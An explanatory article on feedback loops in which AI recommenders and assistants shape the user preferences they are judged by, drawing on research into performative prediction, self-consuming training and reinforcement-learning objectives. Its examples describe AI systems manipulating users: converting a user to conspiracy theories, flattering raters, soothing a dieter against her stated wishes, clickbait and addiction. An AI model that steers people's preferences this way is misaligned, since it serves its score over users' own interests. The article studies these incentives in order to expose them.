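# Self-fulfilling loops between people and AI: how AI systems shape the preferences they are judged by, and how such loops might be broken

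## What the loop is and why good results can hide it

Many AI systems exist to give people what they want. A video site picks the next clip, a chatbot words an answer, and an assistant chooses which news stories go into a summary. To do this, the system needs some picture of its users' preferences, which range from a passing wish for a shorter answer to lifelong moral values. But preferences change, partly because of what the system shows people. A preference loop occurs when an AI system learns people's preferences and changes them by acting on them, and its developers then train or judge it on the changed preferences.

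A system inside such a loop can score very well while holding people to what they used to want or moving them towards something new. Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human preferences, does not account for the loop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods assume static preferences, although people's preferences change over time and AI systems can influence them.

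### How an AI system learns what people want

Nobody can write down in advance everything that would make an answer or a recommendation good, so developers use a stand-in called a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. A crude reward function might count clicks. Training then adjusts the system towards outcomes that score well.

Chatbots usually learn what people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls RLHF arguably the most common approach to alignment.

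Recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or posts, learn mostly from behaviour. Some use reinforcement learning to maximize a running total of clicks or other engagement. As Carroll and colleagues note, each click comes from the person as she is at that moment. The total therefore reflects whatever tastes she has when she clicks, including any that earlier recommendations gave her.

Personalization fits a system to one user. An assistant with a memory can keep updating its model of that user from her past conversations, corrections and ratings, so the loop can run between one person and one assistant.

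### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The idea behind the loop is older than AI. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Such a prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads to new behaviour "which makes the originally false conception come true". His example is a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

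*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds that at least some of the people involved must get cause and effect backwards, a condition Merton left implicit. The depositors think they are reacting to a failing bank and do not see that they are causing the failure. To test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, Biggs asks what would have happened had the belief been different. For example, a teacher's high opinion of a student is self-fulfilling if a low opinion would have produced a weaker student. If the student would have done well regardless, the opinion merely reflected talent.

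In writing about AI, "self-fulfilling" now covers several things that are easy to confuse. Much of the literature deals with predictions that cause the event they predict. A low credit score, for instance, raises the cost of borrowing and so makes default more likely. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for the general case, in which deploying a model changes the data that later test it. A preference loop is a case of this kind in which the system changes what a person wants and is then judged by those wants. Some researchers also use the phrase for a separate problem, in which AI models learn bad behaviour from texts about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding documents about misbehaving AI to a model's training text raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the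 rate to 9%.

### The loop in four steps

Suppose a reader asks an assistant for a daily news digest suited to her interests.

1. The system learns a preference. From her request and her first week of ratings, the assistant builds a picture of her: a good deal of technology, some science, a little local politics.
2. The system acts on it. Technology stories go to the top and get the most room. The city council's budget gets a line, and in some weeks nothing.
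3. The person changes. She follows the technology stories from day to day, gets to know the people in them and begins to care how things turn out. She loses the thread of local politics, and the occasional item about it now bores her.
4. The changed preference becomes the new standard. She gives the digest five stars where she used to give three. The assistant updates its picture of her from those ratings, and its developers count her as a satisfied user.

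Then the cycle starts again, with evidence that the assistant helped to produce. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle for recommender systems on large platforms. Users' choices supply the training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training.

Products like the one in the example exist, although the change in the reader is a supposition. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced daily updates that ChatGPT researched overnight using the user's chat history, memory and direct feedback. The company expected this guidance to make the updates more personal over time. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, the selection aimed to balance personalization with discovery, so that users would see some new subjects alongside familiar ones. OpenAI has since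 moved daily briefings into ChatGPT's scheduled tasks. Google's equivalent, which covers a user's tasks and emails among other things, opened to Americans without a subscription in September 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*. Chatbots are still a minor source of news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a Reuters Institute report in which weekly use rose from 7% to 10% of audiences worldwide.

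The loop can start even if the assistant's first guess about her was right. Merton required the initial belief to be false, but Biggs requires only that it be "false or arbitrary", in the sense that a different belief would have created a different reality. An assistant can start with an accurate picture of the reader and, by acting on it every morning, keep her interested in things she would otherwise have outgrown. This is called entrenchment, in which a preference becomes harder to revise because an AI system keeps acting on it.

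Her rising ratings have at least three possible explanations. The assistant may have got better at finding what she had liked all along, or her interests may have shifted towards what it gave her. Or her interests may have stayed the same while she began to rate more generously, out of habit or because she forgot what she was missing. Biggs's test would distinguish between these explanations if anyone could run it. It would check whether she would now be just as pleased with a digest full of council meetings if the assistant had guessed in week one that she cared mostly about local politics.

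### Errors without error signals

We normally discover that a prediction was mistaken when events turn out differently. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling prophecies lack this safeguard, and they explain why with a story about two police captains.

The captains' city has hired data scientists to predict each day's crime hotspots. Unknown to everyone, a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. More officers notice and record more crime, so after a month the records largely match the predictions, and she trusts them more. The other captain only wants to share out the hard patrols fairly, so she rotates officers through the hotspots without changing how many go there. After a month, her records show no more crime there than elsewhere.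 This surprises her, and she starts looking for the fault.

Both women had the same worthless predictions, but the one whose own actions made them come true got at most a faint warning. Extra patrols do not guarantee arrests, so some of her predictions could still fail. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals". They add that diligence may not help. When nobody understands why a system predicts what it does, the best check available is often to compare its predictions with what happened. Self-fulfilling predictions pass that check, and each pass becomes a reason to rely on the system more. A controlled trial, with a comparison group in which nobody acts on the predictions, could expose the problem, but people often need to use a prediction before they have time to run one.

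The captains are invented, but the problem can occur even when the software works and the data are good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that some accurate medical models do harm and still look good afterwards. In their illustration, a hospital wants to cut back on radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps treating the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model still separates them well.

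### When the standard of success moves

The hospital can still find out whether the model did harm, because survival means the same thing before and after the model arrives, and nearly everyone agrees that more of it is better. In the simplest setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, the hospital needs only three facts: whether the predicted outcome is a good one, whether it used to treat everybody or nobody, and whether the model's ability to tell patients apart rose or fell after deployment.

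In the news digest case, the first of those facts is already hard to settle, because whether a morning full of technology news is a good outcome depends on when the reader is asked. Six months ago she would have said no, or not entirely. Today she says yes and means it. In the police and hospital cases, the people in charge misread a result that they could have read correctly with better records. Here there may be nothing to misread. The ratings can be an honest and accurate report of what she now wants and still not show whether the assistant served her or changed her.

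Carroll and colleagues give another example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about her diet. So it does that and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up "truly satisfied" and would now say the assistant has done well, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

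King and Mertens describe two ways a prophecy about a student can come true. The teacher may set harder work because she expects more, and the student improves. Or the student stays the same and the teacher marks more generously. In a school, a second examiner could tell which had happened. The reader of the digest is both the student and the examiner, so whatever changes her interests may also change her marking.

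Continued use is no better as a check. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust trap" for a condition in which use stays high even though a user and her assistant have together drifted out of step with the world around them. This happens in their mathematical model of personal assistants because use depends on how closely the assistant's picture of the user matches her current values.

The reader's new interests may be fine. People have always picked up tastes from whoever supplies them. Pedreschi and colleagues mention librarians, friends and television advertising, and nobody thinks a reader is wronged when a librarian gets her interested in history. What makes a change of preference legitimate is a hard question, but the fact that such influence is common gives no reason to trust her ratings as evidence that this change was good. The ratings can also make a good change look bad. *Can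 an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay by R. S. Kim, describes a system that correctly predicts that a person will withdraw from social life and then helps her stay engaged. Its prediction looks wrong because its help worked. Similarly, a digest that widened the reader's interests might get poor ratings for a few weeks while she got used to unfamiliar subjects.

### Why nobody has to misbehave

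A preference loop can form without the disobedient system or manipulative company found in many stories about AI going wrong, though either could make it worse. In the digest example, the reader asked for stories suited to her interests, and the assistant supplied them. She rated them honestly. The developers checked the ratings, as a responsible company would, and saw them go up.

King and Mertens trace typical cases to what they call a process mistake, which means treating something as independent of one's own activity when that activity affects it. The first police captain treats the recorded crime rate as a fact about the neighbourhood, though it partly reflects where she sent her officers. The digest's developers make the same mistake if they treat the reader's interests as independent of the digest. The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because those who made the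 prediction can say they were only predicting, while those who used it can say they had good reason to act on it.

A more accurate system would not necessarily help either. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study of feedback loops in recommender systems. It found that users' interests degenerated quickly even when the recommender predicted what they liked with perfect accuracy. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items both slowed the degeneration.

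## How a deployed model changes the data that tests it

Machine learning developers usually fit a model to past data, test it on more data from the same source, and assume that releasing it won't change that source. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It includes recommendations among the cases where the assumption fails, because they shape what people prefer and therefore what they consume.

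In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, since a forecast that people believed would change what they did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. The three economists showed that a correct public forecast can exist if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the prediction changes. On a square graph with every possible prediction along the bottom and the outcome it would cause up the side, the curve must then cross the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome. They did not work out how to find such a forecast, but ordinary retraining often finds one.

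### A reader who comes to want more politics

Suppose a reader, left to herself, wants two hours of political news a week. An assistant predicts how much she wants and fills her digest to match. Reading the digest changes how much she wants. If the assistant predicts *p* hours, she now wants 2 + *p*/2 hours.

The developers train the first model on a user's habits from before she had the assistant, and it predicts that she wants 2 hours. Once they release it, she wants 3, so the prediction is an hour short. They retrain the model on the new data and release it again, and she again wants more than it predicts, but by less than an hour.

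| Version | Model predicts (hours) | She then wants (hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The process stops at 4, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. The developers see a model whose error started at an hour and shrank with every version. Over the same period, her interest in politics doubled. The error figures would be the same for a reader who had wanted four hours all along and an assistant whose estimates were slow to reach that number.

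### Stable points and when retraining reaches them

Perdomo and colleagues describe this with three ingredients. A model has settings, θ. Releasing it produces data, D(θ). A loss, ℓ, measures how wrong the model is on each piece of data. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own release produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from D(θ)

The settings appear twice in this formula, once in the predictions and once in the data, so a model can be good in two senses. A *stable point* is a model that fits the data from its own release at least as well as any other model would fit those data, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

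Retraining reaches a unique stable point if people do not react too strongly. More exactly, Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges when

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The strong convexity, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best settings. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

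For the reader, ε is one half, since each extra predicted hour adds half an hour to what she wants. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. Because ε is less than this ratio, retraining converges, and each round halves the distance to 4.

If her reaction were stronger, and she wanted 2 + 1.5*p*, the predictions would be 2, 5, 9.5 and so on, rising until she ran out of hours. A prediction can also push the outcome in the opposite direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert who all take the route that their navigation app predicts will be fastest, and jam it. Perdomo and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half, and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the predictions then alternate between 0 and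 1 for ever, and no stable point exists.

A loop can also have several stable points. A reader might ignore politics until her digest contains enough of it for her to follow the story, and then become absorbed. She could have one stable point at half an hour of politics a week and another at five hours, and the assistant's first guess would determine which one she reaches. A model at either point would pass every test its developers ran.

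Recent work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reach it if developers may switch at random between several models. These are the methods whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to reach stability with exponentially fewer releases. Both results allow people's behaviour to jump suddenly when the model changes. They are useful to anyone who wants a model that does not need constant repair. But because so many methods reach stability, the fact that a model is stable is weak evidence of anything else.

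### Why a good fit says nothing about her good

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never give a reason to change the model. Developers can easily test for stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether anything changes. Optimality is much harder to check, since data gathered under one model do not show how people would have behaved under another.

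Aiming for the optimal model rather than a stable one can mean influencing people more. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. If the coin's chance of heads is a built-in 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, their formulas give a stable prediction of 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, which is too high, as the coin then lands heads about 77% of the time. Yet its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

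Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering risk, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering moves people to where the model can do better. Ordinary retraining aims only at learning, since each round takes the current data as given, but it can still move people, as the example of the reader shows. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm with enough influence over a population can deliberately steer it to produce data that suit the firm.

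When the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly with the data, stable points and optima are close together, and they get closer as people react less to the model. Without such conditions, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model under comparison. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this can happen even when the model's predictions match the observed frequencies perfectly. For example, suppose an event's chance of happening always equals the published forecast. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting the outcome, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would be right every time.

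For the politics reader, the stable point and the optimum coincide. At four hours the error is zero, and no model can do better. But both standards measure only the gap between what the model predicts and what she wants. The results would be the same whether the extra two hours had made her a better-informed voter or deprived her of two hours of sleep, and they would be the same if the topic were betting tips instead of politics.

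One reply is that developers chose this loss and could choose another. Perdomo points out that a loss can reward a particular outcome instead of accuracy. Some American school districts already care more about the outcome than about accuracy when they use predictions. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, they predict which students are unlikely to graduate, spend money on helping them, and are glad when a prediction turns out wrong. This works because the districts know that they want more students to graduate. Developers writing such a loss for the reader would have to decide how much politics she ought to want.

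### When a model's outputs become its training data

The reader changed the data by changing her mind, but a model can also affect its data more directly, when its own outputs end up in the next training set. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied this in *Data Feedback Loops*, when AI-written text and AI-made labels were starting to spread across the web pages that developers used for training.

In one example, a dataset contains photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always chooses the likelier label tags every new photo "nurse". Once these new photos have doubled the size of the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" has risen from 67% to 83%, and the next model is trained on that data. A model that instead labels photos "nurse" two thirds of the time gets more of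 them wrong, but it keeps the share at 67%.

Their main theorem generalizes the example. Suppose that a model trained on any such dataset differs from it in bias by at most δ, and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. Suppose also that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. The total drift then never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds there are. With four model-labelled examples for every human-labelled one, the limit is 5δ.

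The experiments mostly fit this account. When half the images in a dataset showed dogs and the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. Gender labels were much less stable. In scenes of activities the dataset already associated with women, such as cooking, human annotators labelled 70% of people female. The first model labelled 90% of people in these scenes female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. For activities associated with men, the labels drifted towards male.

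With GPT-2, an early language model, the result depended on the method of generating text. When the researchers searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of stray quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When they drew words at random according to their probability, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. So bias grows most when a model always produces what is most common in its data.

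Taori and Hashimoto assume that human-labelled examples always come from the same unchanging population, and this assumption keeps the drift within limits. They name it as a limitation, since the pictures people take and the topics they write about would change, for example because of new products.

### Language models in a self-consuming performative loop

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, added users' reactions to the loop in which developers train a language model on its own writing. People whom the model serves badly stop using it, so their group sends fewer requests and the mix of users shifts. Without access to user data from live products, the researchers simulated these departures by cutting one group's share of the data on a fixed schedule.

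Their first task was continuing news articles. Over three rounds they lowered the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22%. After each round the model continued 1,000 articles, half from each side, and a classifier labeled the political lean of the results. An unbiased model should score about 50% right-leaning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, started at 56%. When each round built on the previous version, it reached 71%, compared with 60% when they used human-written articles with the same shift in the mix. When each round restarted from the original model, it reached 65%, compared with 61% with human text. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points in either case, so a developer who tracked only that score would have seen little sign of a problem.

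The second task measured whether models favoured factual over creative writing, and this tendency also grew as the share of creative examples fell to zero. The third compared accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems. The gap narrowed, but overall accuracy fell too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the shifting mix of users speeds up the growth of bias, and in most comparisons with a loop that reused the same prompts every round, it did. But they also ran a version with fresh prompts and a constant mix of users. On the news task with Llama 2 7B, an older model, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 75% with the constant mix and to 74% with the shifting one. In that test, training on the model's own writing is enough to explain the rise, even if no users leave.

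The training method also mattered. The lean grew when the researchers trained the model to imitate examples, but it ended slightly lower than it began when they used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. This exception could be important because companies also train chatbots on comparisons between answers. However, an automatic check for garbled text chose the better answer in each pair, so the test is little evidence of what would happen if human tastes decided. Wang and colleagues also report that reweighting the training data reduced the bias.

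The phrase "preference bias" in this study refers to the lean of the model's output. No person's preferences changed, because no people took part.

### When the affected data are preferences

Earlier studies of such loops found that if people choose which outputs go into the next training set and their tastes stay fixed, the model gradually comes to produce what they like. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, also assumed fixed tastes, but found that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection sometimes leaves a model less aligned with its users.

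*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated loop in which a model and its user's preferences change each other. In each round, the user picks favourites from the model's outputs, the model trains on those favourites, and the user's preferences drift towards the model's average output. If the model trains on nothing else, it can end up producing only one item, which is also the only item the user wants. This can happen with any item on offer, and an item with a big enough head start wins, which the researchers call "winner lock-in". They tested this with an image generator and ten kinds of picture. When the simulated user began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user began by preferring cats, cats took over.

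These runs show less about changing preferences than the theory does. The user wanted only aeroplanes from the start, and their preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Nearly all the change was therefore in the model, and the effect on the user was closer to entrenchment than to a change of taste.

Real images prevented the takeover when they made up 90% of every round and were spread evenly over the ten kinds. The output then stayed close to even, whichever picture the user had liked at first. Wei and colleagues also proved that with a large enough share of real data the system always reaches the same end state. At the experiment's settings, however, the proof applies only if model-made data are less than about one part in ten billion, so the evidence for stability with 10% model-made data comes from the experiment alone.

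The guarantee also means that, if the end state is the same from every starting point, the user's original preferences have no effect on it. Someone who began by loving aeroplanes ends up wanting roughly whatever mixture the developers put in the real data. This corrects a model's drift towards a single kind of picture, but it also replaces one influence on the user's taste with another.

The standard of success doesn't change for outcomes such as deaths or loan defaults, but the reader's standard changes with her preferences, so fresh human data help less. In Taori and Hashimoto's setting, labels from people move the model back towards where it started, whereas new ratings from the reader would move it towards her changed preferences.

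The basic theory also leaves out how past experience shapes preferences. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the original framework people respond to each model as if it were the first. Under the formula 2 + *p*/2, the reader would return to two hours a week as soon as the assistant was taken away, even after months at four. More recent "stateful" versions include the effects of the past, which can change the result. For example, if the two hours she would want on her own gradually rise towards the amount she has got used to, each increase raises the level at which retraining would settle. She then gets used to that higher level, and the predictions no longer stop at four.

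## When training rewards a system for changing what people want

The reader in the last example came to want more politics because retraining kept fitting the model to her current interests as they changed. That process gave no extra reward for changing her interests. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores a whole series of actions. If a video today makes someone easier to please next month, and next month counts towards the score, training can favour the video for that reason alone.

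### A decision process in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the world is in some state, *s*, at each step. The system takes an action, *a*, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A single reward function scores every step. The goal of training is to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that yields the most total reward on average over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

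In a DR-MDP the person also has a condition, written here as *c*, and each condition comes with its own reward function. The transition rule covers both:

T(*s′*, *c′* | *s*, *c*, *a*) = the chance that *s* and *c* become *s′* and *c′* after action *a*

An action can therefore change the world, the person or both, and the person may score the same action highly in one condition and badly in another. Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by the standards of every condition she could reach. Someone then has to decide which condition's scores to use. Treating *c* as one more part of the state tracks how her preferences change but doesn't settle which of them should count.

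A person's condition includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's behaviour, from lasting values to beliefs, moods and tiredness. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her today. Such a method might record a weakness for misleading headlines as a liking for them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a "true" reward function underneath, or that there is one. Because "condition" is defined so broadly, a changed reward function may mean a new moral outlook or just a better mood.

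People's preferences would change without AI too, so the definition of influence needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use a no-AI baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing at every step. A policy influences her if it makes her preferences likely to develop differently from that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences her, so there is no incentive if even one of those policies does not.

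The definition deliberately includes side effects. Suppose a designer rewarded a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The reward would not depend on users, but if random behaviour changed them, every best policy would influence them. So an influence incentive does not imply that the system plans to change anyone. The baseline can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, so when Carroll and colleagues model one, they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

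### How converting Bob pays off

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each exposure at −100 and wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Converted Bob scores each exposure at +100 and wants the assistant to keep showing them, even if he stops believing. Ordinary Bob scores a step in which nothing happens at 10, judging by a second example that they describe as mathematically identical.

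Now suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he holds at that step. Ordinary Bob scores the first exposure −100, and converted Bob scores every later one +100.

| Steps that count | Total if the assistant does nothing | Total if it exposes Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

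With a horizon of three steps or more, the highest-scoring policy is to expose Bob to conspiracy theories every time. This is true even though nobody asked the system to make him a conspiracy theorist and he scores every step sincerely.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where only one change of preferences is possible and the person cannot reverse it. If her average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the change, given a long enough horizon. This holds even if making the change involves a very large loss in score, because the loss occurs only once, while the gain continues.

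One objection is that if the numbers are right, converting Bob does him more good than harm, and the example seems objectionable only because it involves conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of ordinary Bob and converted Bob are on the same scale and can meaningfully be added, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Perhaps ordinary Bob should have given a much lower score if he minded so much. But to protect himself he would have to lower it further for every step added to the horizon, and converted Bob could respond by raising his own score, so the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

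Another of their examples does not rely on conspiracy theories. At first, a person scores a step 5 if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. Once influenced, she scores the same choices 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in both conditions. Yet over ten steps, a system that influences her nine times and then stops collects 185 points, while one that never influences her collects 50. Influencing her earns more, even though she never wants it, because it raises both of her scores by 20 points.

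Diana's example has the same mathematics as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, while energized Diana scores it at +100 and wants more nudges. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would be glad for Diana. Yet no rule based only on the numbers can support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone.

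### Present, final or initial preferences

So far Bob has scored each step by his preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, and they argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to using it.

A designer could instead let the person judge everything at the end. This final reward objective has some appeal, because people often understand what they wanted only in hindsight. But it makes Bob's case worse. If the assistant shows him a conspiracy theory, the converted Bob looks back and gives that first exposure a reward of +100 instead of −100, while doing nothing still gets 10. Even an assistant that optimizes over a single step now gets more reward for influencing him.

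Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF on chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They acknowledge that the comparison is a stretch. It treats each word or fragment of a word in the answer as a step that might shift the rater's opinion, and it assumes that raters return to the same starting point before each new answer. Any such change might last only as long as the rating takes. Still, the comparison helps explain familiar faults such as flattery, an air of authority and the omission of awkward facts, which can all make an answer look better by the time someone finishes reading it.

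One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Under this initial reward objective, the assistant leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he then lost interest on his own, the same policy would draw him back in, against his current wishes.

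Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". One person keeps the same reward function for as long as he uses the system, which is much smaller in scale than a value persisting indefinitely across a society. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he was about to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the chatbot will have kept him in a state of mind that leads him to give the same answer. An assistant can also entrench preferences without any incentive to do so, by continuing to act on outdated information about what its user wants.

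### The reluctant poet

The initial reward objective can reward a system for changing people's preferences, not just for holding them still, even though later preferences never affect the score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

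The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. He comes to dislike his life, scoring it at −10 a step, and the assistant keeps encouraging him for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. The objective was supposed to protect his initial preferences, but every best policy changes them, so it creates an influence incentive. Under the real-time objective, which did so badly with Bob, the assistant would leave Derek alone.

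Another of their examples is less plausible but shows the mechanism more clearly. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. The way to satisfy his original wish is to make him so anxious about dehydration that his target rises to three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, but is worried and disappointed. If a system is always scored by a person's original preferences, it gains nothing by making him easier to please. It can still gain by changing him when the change helps bring about something he originally wanted.

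Carroll and colleagues also compare five other objectives. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing.

### Why changing the horizon does not solve it

Bob's case seems to support using short-sighted systems, because a system that optimises the real-time objective over only one or two steps does not change what he wants. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, because training never covers that many steps.

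Clickbait is the standard counterexample. A misleading headline earns more reward than ordinary news today but disillusions the reader, who then gives lower scores. A system with a horizon of one step considers only the next click, so it picks clickbait. With a longer horizon, the later losses count and the system picks ordinary news. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to count these losses may also be long enough for a system to discover how to make people addicted, which takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical, and when they wrote in 2024, it was still an open question whether real recommender systems find such strategies.

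There is no safe length in between either. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero as the effect wears off. Influence has the higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at five steps and at twenty would find nothing wrong. Other kinds of influence on the same person could score higher over quite different ranges, so a change of horizon that stops rewarding one kind may start rewarding another.

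Developers may not know what horizon they are using, because a system that looks short-sighted can still be optimized over a long one. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. The length of a session also depends on later recommendations, so if the company repeatedly releases the system, collects the results and retrains it, each round gets better at lengthening the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that under ideal conditions this process ends with the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real audiences change and predictions contain errors, and nobody has measured how much these weaken the effect.

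### Incentives that stay hidden until the training method changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*) had already shown in small experiments how a short-sighted system can acquire a long-term incentive. They distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether it affects behaviour. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if, with enough training, the learning method would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if no amount of training would lead to this. A system may still not act on a revealed incentive, for example because it has too little data.

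In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, even though each learner was still trained to maximize only the current reward. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores when the best were selected, so they were the ones copied.

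Q-learning, another short-sighted method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection. Its current choice tended to match its previous one, so it often cooperated in the same round that it received the reward for having cooperated the round before.

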